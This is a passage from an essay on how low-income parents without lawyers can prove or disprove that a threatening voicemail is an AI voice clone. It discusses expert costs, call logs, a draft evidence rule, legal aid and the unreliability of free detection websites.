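An expert opinion on the voicemail would probably cost several thousand dollars. ComplexDiscovery's *The Pricing Pulse* (2026) describes a survey of 53 people who buy or sell electronic evidence services, nearly all of them American. Just over half put a forensic examination at $350 to $550 an hour, and 30% put it lower. About a quarter put expert testimony above $550 an hour. Many of the respondents' clients are companies, but JurisPro's directory entry *Mr. Bryan Neumeister* lists a similar rate of $375 an hour for audio and video work. At $350 to $550 an hour, ten hours on the voicemail would cost $3,500 to $5,500, not including testimony.

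Creative Forensic, a firm in Maine, lists flat fees on a page marked 2015, so its current prices may be higher. It charged $3,500 to authenticate one recorded conversation, at least $4,500 to compare a disputed voice with a known one, and $2,000 for an affidavit. A parent who wanted all three would have paid at least $10,000 in advance, with no refund.

The firm also waited five days for an ordinary cheque to clear before starting. In California and Washington, B might receive the papers only about five days before the hearing, so the examiner might not open the file until after the hearing. The examiner also needs the original message and some genuine recordings of B, which the parents may take weeks to agree on or obtain.

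The median American household earned about $84,000 in 2024, or $7,000 a month before tax, and each parent usually has less than that after a separation. The ten-hour examination would cost a parent earning $15 an hour six to nine weeks' full pay. Many petitioners are even poorer. Counsel for Justice's *Domestic Violence Project* helped 1,692 survivors in 2025, and 95% of them qualified as very low-income.

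### If the voicemail is genuine

Suppose A and B live in Washington, neither has a lawyer, and B did leave the threat. A needs to describe the threat in a sworn statement. The court does not gather evidence, so the judge will not see a police report or the papers from an earlier case unless A files them, according to the Northwest Justice Project. The judge will not consider a letter from A's sister unless she signs it under penalty of perjury.

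A party without a lawyer must file the recording and have a copy served on the other party before the day of the hearing. A judge who first sees evidence at the hearing will probably postpone the case or ignore the evidence. Counties differ on how to submit audio, so the party also has to ask the clerk. Filing the petition is free, but the party may lose a day's pay to do it.

A person could follow all of this advice carefully and still be unprepared, because the legal aid guide does not cover AI fakes. At the hearing, B swears that the voice is a clone and says anyone can make one now. A answers, truthfully, "I know your voice." That answer allows the judge to consider the voicemail, but it gives no reason to believe A over B. The call log from A's online phone account might have provided one. A could have downloaded it for free in ten minutes, but did not know before the hearing that the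 call would be in dispute.

The custody trial is harder for A because the judge must apply the evidence rules strictly. A has to explain whose phone it is, when the message arrived, how A knows B's voice, and that the file in court is the same message. If B objects that the message is hearsay, A needs to answer that it is B's own statement. A lawyer would do this in two minutes, but without a lawyer to ask about those four facts, A may describe the marriage instead and fail to get the message admitted.

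A may also need B's phone records. Lawyers can usually sign subpoenas themselves, but A has to get one from the court clerk and then find out how to serve it on a phone company whose legal department may be in another state.

### If the voicemail is a clone

Now suppose that A made the message with cloning software and left it in A's voicemail from a number disguised as B's. B learns of the message when B is served with the temporary order. B will naturally want to phone A and demand an explanation, but that call would violate the order and could get B arrested, so B's first task is to read the order and obey it.

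B then has perhaps five court days to prepare. B needs to file a sworn denial with a call log for that Tuesday, and someone else must deliver A's copy because B cannot contact A. Getting the log may take more than five court days if B has a prepaid phone with no online account. The deadline to request A's original message has already passed, so B must ask the judge for a postponement and will probably stay under the order until the new date.

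At the hearing, A's phone shows a call from B's number at 9.14, and B's printed call records show no such call. The records support B, because someone else could have made the call appear to come from B's number, but B downloaded them at home, and anyone can edit a PDF. The judge may want certified records, which would mean another postponement. If B does not know to explain that callers can disguise their numbers, the judge may conclude that B made the call.

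B is also less likely to have had help. *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* (2022), a study of American civil courts, found that organised legal help went only to petitioners. That is understandable where most petitioners need protection, but a falsely accused respondent may have nobody to mention the call log.

In both versions, the lying parent has known from the beginning that the recording would be disputed and has had time to prepare, but the truthful parent usually finds out late. The call log is free and can help either parent. However, B has to think of it within days of losing access to the children, whereas A had it available when writing the petition.

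### The custody trial under draft Rule 901(c)

Draft Rule 901(c) would not have to apply at Washington's protective order hearing, so it would make a difference mainly at the custody trial. Each truthful parent would face a different set of tasks:

| Step | Truthful A, genuine voicemail | Truthful B, cloned voicemail |
|---|---|---|
| Before trial | Notice that B's objection requires a response, and collect records | Tell A and the court about the evidence of fabrication |
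| First showing | Argue that B's denial is not enough | Produce a call log or an expert's report |
| If the judge finds B's evidence sufficient | Prove that the voicemail is more likely than not authentic | Point out that A has only recognised a voice |
| Likely cost | Nothing if the phone records show the call, thousands if they do not | Nothing if B has a complete call log, thousands if not |

The draft would help B if B had the log, because A could no longer rely on recognising the voice to authenticate the recording. Without the log, B would have only a sworn denial, which might not shift the burden. Under the drafting note in Furman's report, a "broad claim" that something is a deepfake would not be enough, and a frightened parent without a lawyer might well say nothing more specific.

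The draft could hurt A if B had made the call from a friend's phone. B's log would then be accurate but misleading, because it would not show the call. B could produce the log, the judge could find it sufficient, and A would have to prove that the call came from B. Unless A knew whose phone it was and could find the friend, A would need an expert. Under present law, A's testimony would get the same voicemail admitted, and the judge would weigh the recording against the log.

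Delfino (2025), in *Deepfakes on Trial 2.0*, proposes a version that would cost both parents more. The opponent would need expert testimony, forensic evidence or an AI-detection analysis, and a free detection website could be the only option an innocent B can afford. The proponent would then have to authenticate the item in the usual way and also prove that it is reliable. She argues that this would spread the costs of litigation more fairly, because the proponent is in the best position to supply the proof. A does have better access to the original file, having the phone, but is not in the best position to pay for the proof, and in a protective order case the proponent is often the person who has just fled.

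A state that adopted the federal draft could reduce the harm by having the judge tell both parties, in plain language, when the burden has shifted and what kinds of proof would meet it. Otherwise A might not realise that the sentence that was enough at the protective order hearing is no longer enough.

### Evidence an abused parent may not have

Keeping the phone, which is the standard advice, can be dangerous. An abusive partner who knows the passcode or has installed tracking software may be able to read A's messages to a shelter or follow A there. Resetting the phone removes that risk but destroys the evidence. A could export the message, switch the phone off and leave it with a lawyer or a trusted friend, though the phone suddenly going offline may alert the person monitoring it. A should ask a domestic violence advocate about timing before changing anything.

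If both phones are on a family plan in B's name, B can download the call records and A cannot. B can also see A's calls to a lawyer or a helpline. Because B controls the cheapest evidence in the case and would be exposed by it, A needs the judge either to order B to produce the records or to authorise a subpoena for them.

Sometimes only a copy survives. A may have played the voicemail for a sister, who recorded it on her own phone a week before B smashed the phone that held the original. The copy shows the date the sister recorded it but not the caller's number. Current law lets A use the copy because A did not destroy the original in bad faith. If the burden shifted to A under the draft rule, an examiner would have little to examine. The sister should bring her phone to court and testify about when she made the copy and what A told her that day, since her recording at least shows that the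 message existed before A went to court.

People who have lived through violence may remember events out of order or sound flat when describing something terrible. If a party says a recording was made on Wednesday and the phone shows Tuesday, a judge may take an ordinary slip as a sign that the recording is fake. The judge can avoid this by looking at the phone's date before testing the party's memory of it. An abused person who testifies may also have to answer questions from the abuser, if the abuser has no lawyer either.

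Postponements are harder for some people than others. The Connecticut Bar Foundation's *Program to Provide Legal Counsel to Indigent Persons in Restraining Order Cases* (2026) links missed hearings to fear, trauma, childcare, transport, work and the lack of a safe way to communicate. In Maryland in April 2026, 386 of the 1,086 denials and dismissals of protective petitions at the temporary and final stages happened because the petitioner failed to appear. Judges denied 196 because the petitioner had not met the burden of proof. If B asks for time to have the voicemail examined, A has to find childcare and face B again, and B may know that A will struggle to do it.

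An opponent with money can make this worse. B's examiner might report that a short, compressed voicemail "cannot exclude" cloning, and A would have nobody to explain that the same is true of almost any voicemail. In Maryland, though, when only one side had a lawyer, it was more often the petitioner. The April figures imply 210 such hearings, compared with 129 where only the respondent had one. A wealthy parent who has faked a recording can just as easily exploit a poor parent who is telling the truth.

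### Who could pay for an expert

Under Rule 706, a federal judge can appoint a neutral expert, and states have similar rules, such as section 730 of California's Evidence Code. But in an ordinary civil case the parties pay the expert, in shares the judge sets. Parents who cannot afford their own examiners cannot split the cost of a neutral one either. In California the county pays in criminal and juvenile court cases, so an accused parent could have a publicly funded expert in a child protection case but might not have one in a custody case about the same conduct.

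Runyon presents Erica Yew's idea of keeping audio examiners on call, as courts do for competence hearings, as a way to help parties who cannot afford private experts. But competence hearings are mostly part of criminal cases, and the public pays for them. A family court would need a budget as well as a list of examiners to have recordings examined. Timms Law (2026), an English firm, cautions that appointing an expert may be disproportionate in a given case and that the expert may not reach a definite answer.

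Fee shifting works best when one parent has money. California judges can order the better-off parent to help pay the other's legal costs during the case, and a parent without a lawyer can ask for money to hire one. An early order is much more useful than one at the end because examiners want payment in advance. If one parent claims that the other's voicemail evidence is a clone, the judge could have the challenger advance the examiner's fee and reserve the right to make the other parent repay it if the claim proves true. None of this helps when both parents are poor, and a forger with no assets can ignore an order to repay.

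A shared state laboratory would spread the cost over everyone. Some public forensic institutes already take civil work, but they charge for it. *Office of the Medical Examiner Service Fees*, the 2023 price list of the public Southwestern Institute of Forensic Sciences in Dallas, set consultations at $460 an hour in civil cases and $259 in criminal ones, and civil testimony at $635. These prices are for medical examiners, but they suggest that public ownership alone does not make experts affordable.

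The total cost might still be modest. If 1% of Kentucky's 21,636 domestic violence petitions in a year needed eight hours of audio examination at the Dallas rate, the state would pay about $800,000. The 1% is a guess, and demand would rise if people could easily use a free examination to delay a hearing. A judge should therefore have to approve each request after looking at the phone records. The laboratory would also need to publish its error rates on modern voice clones, because a weakness in its methods would affect every disputed voicemail in the state, rather than the few cases a private examiner handles. Even a good laboratory would usually be too slow for a hearing two weeks after filing.

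### Forms and questions from the judge

In both versions of the voicemail case, the truthful parent mainly lacked advice that a form can supply. On the petition, the court could ask which phone received a recording and whether the petitioner still has it, and request a screenshot of the phone's own list and a call log for that day. The papers served on the respondent could include a similar page telling anyone who denies making the call to bring their call log for that day, and to ask the court for help if they cannot get it. Telling forgers to expect this check does little harm, because A still cannot change the records of B's phone company.

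Simpler forms have long had supporters. Law360's *3 Reforms To Help Pro Se Litigants Tackle Family Court Forms* argues that people must find, complete and submit the right form before a family court can give them any relief. The effect of better forms and self-help desks on results is less clear. *From Victims to Litigants* (MacDowell, 2016) studied domestic violence self-help programmes in two western states and noted that little was known about how well such services worked. Courts could test the page about recordings at low cost by introducing it in some counties first and comparing how many parties there and in other counties arrive with phone records.

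A judge can also ask for what a party has failed to bring, but *Judges in Lawyerless Courts* found that this happens less than reformers hoped. Judges in quite different jurisdictions kept procedures complicated and exercised tight control over how people presented evidence. The study attributes this to unclear ethical guidance, traditional ideas of the judge's role, crowded schedules and one-sided legal help. The ethical worry is partly misplaced, because the American Bar Association's model code of judicial conduct allows reasonable accommodations so that people without lawyers can have a fair hearing.

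There are limits to how much a judge can help. A judge acts as one parent's lawyer by telling that parent to object that a voicemail is hearsay, or by questioning one parent sceptically for ten minutes and the other for one. Asking both parents to show the calls on their phones for the night in question is different, because the judge does not know in advance whom the answer will help. A fixed set of questions makes this easier to defend, since every party gets the same ones. Washington State's E2SHB 1320 Stakeholder Group, named after the bill that led to its work, lists a protection order script and a bench card on parties without lawyers among its resources for judges. Including two questions about recordings in such a script would add about a minute to a hearing.

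### Advocates and lawyers for part of a case

Connecticut pays legal aid lawyers to help people on low incomes apply for restraining orders. Between July 2025 and March 2026, 75% of the applicants whom these lawyers represented at an evidentiary hearing won longer-term protection. The Connecticut Bar Foundation, which runs the programme, compares this with 32% for people without lawyers in national research published in 2015. The gap probably exaggerates the lawyers' effect, because the two figures come from different places and decades, and because lawyers may advise people with weak cases not to go ahead, which raises the success rate of the rest.

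In one of the foundation's examples, a woman's ex-husband was threatening her over social media from an out-of-state prison, using a smuggled device. A judge denied the application she wrote herself because she had trouble describing what he was doing and how serious it was. A legal aid lawyer helped her write a new one, and a judge granted a full temporary order. The foundation chose the story to support its programme, but it is plausible, and a parent trying to explain a disguised phone number could fail in the same way.

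State law caps each grant at $200,000, or $400,000 for the busiest of the five districts. If every district received one grant at its cap, the programme would cost $1.2 million a year. At the current rate of about 936 new cases a year, that is roughly $1,300 a case, much less than the ten-hour audio examination would cost. Many of the cases involve only advice before filing, which might be enough for A or B.

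Parents who do not qualify for legal aid can sometimes hire a lawyer for one task, such as preparing the phone records or conducting the hearing, instead of the whole case. An hour with a lawyer who knows about call logs would help a truthful parent on either side more than an hour with an examiner, and should come first. The parent needs to know exactly what the lawyer will not do, because someone who thinks the lawyer is handling the subpoena may miss the deadline for it.

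Domestic violence advocates can explain the process, go to court with a survivor and plan for safety, but they generally cannot give legal advice. They are not always available. On 10 September 2025, 46% of Maryland's domestic violence programmes provided court accompaniment or legal support, according to the National Network to End Domestic Violence's *20th Annual Domestic Violence Counts Report* (2026). An innocent B cannot expect help from these programmes, and a legal aid office that already represents A cannot advise B. Court facilitators help either side with procedure, so they are better placed to give B the page about phone records. Funding lawyers for respondents as well would cost more and sometimes help an abuser, but it would also catch some fakes that courts now miss.

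### Free detectors

A parent who cannot pay an examiner may upload a disputed voicemail to a free detection website and be misled by the result. A parent with a genuine recording may decide not to use it because the site rates it "87% AI." A parent whose voice was cloned may give up and accept worse custody terms because the site labels the clone "human." Most downloadable models in the Podonos benchmark did little better than chance, and detection websites rarely identify the model they use.

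People also find a confident score hard to ignore. Delfino describes a review of 22 experiments on spotting fake images and videos, in which AI help made people noticeably more accurate but also led them to trust it too much. Some changed their answers because the software gave a wrong one. A judge with no expert in the room could make the same mistake, and so could a court facilitator trying to help.

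Uploading the voicemail to an unknown website is also risky, because it may mention the child's name or the place where A is staying, and the site's operator may keep the recording. Self-help centres should advise people not to use these sites and to spend the time getting the call log instead.
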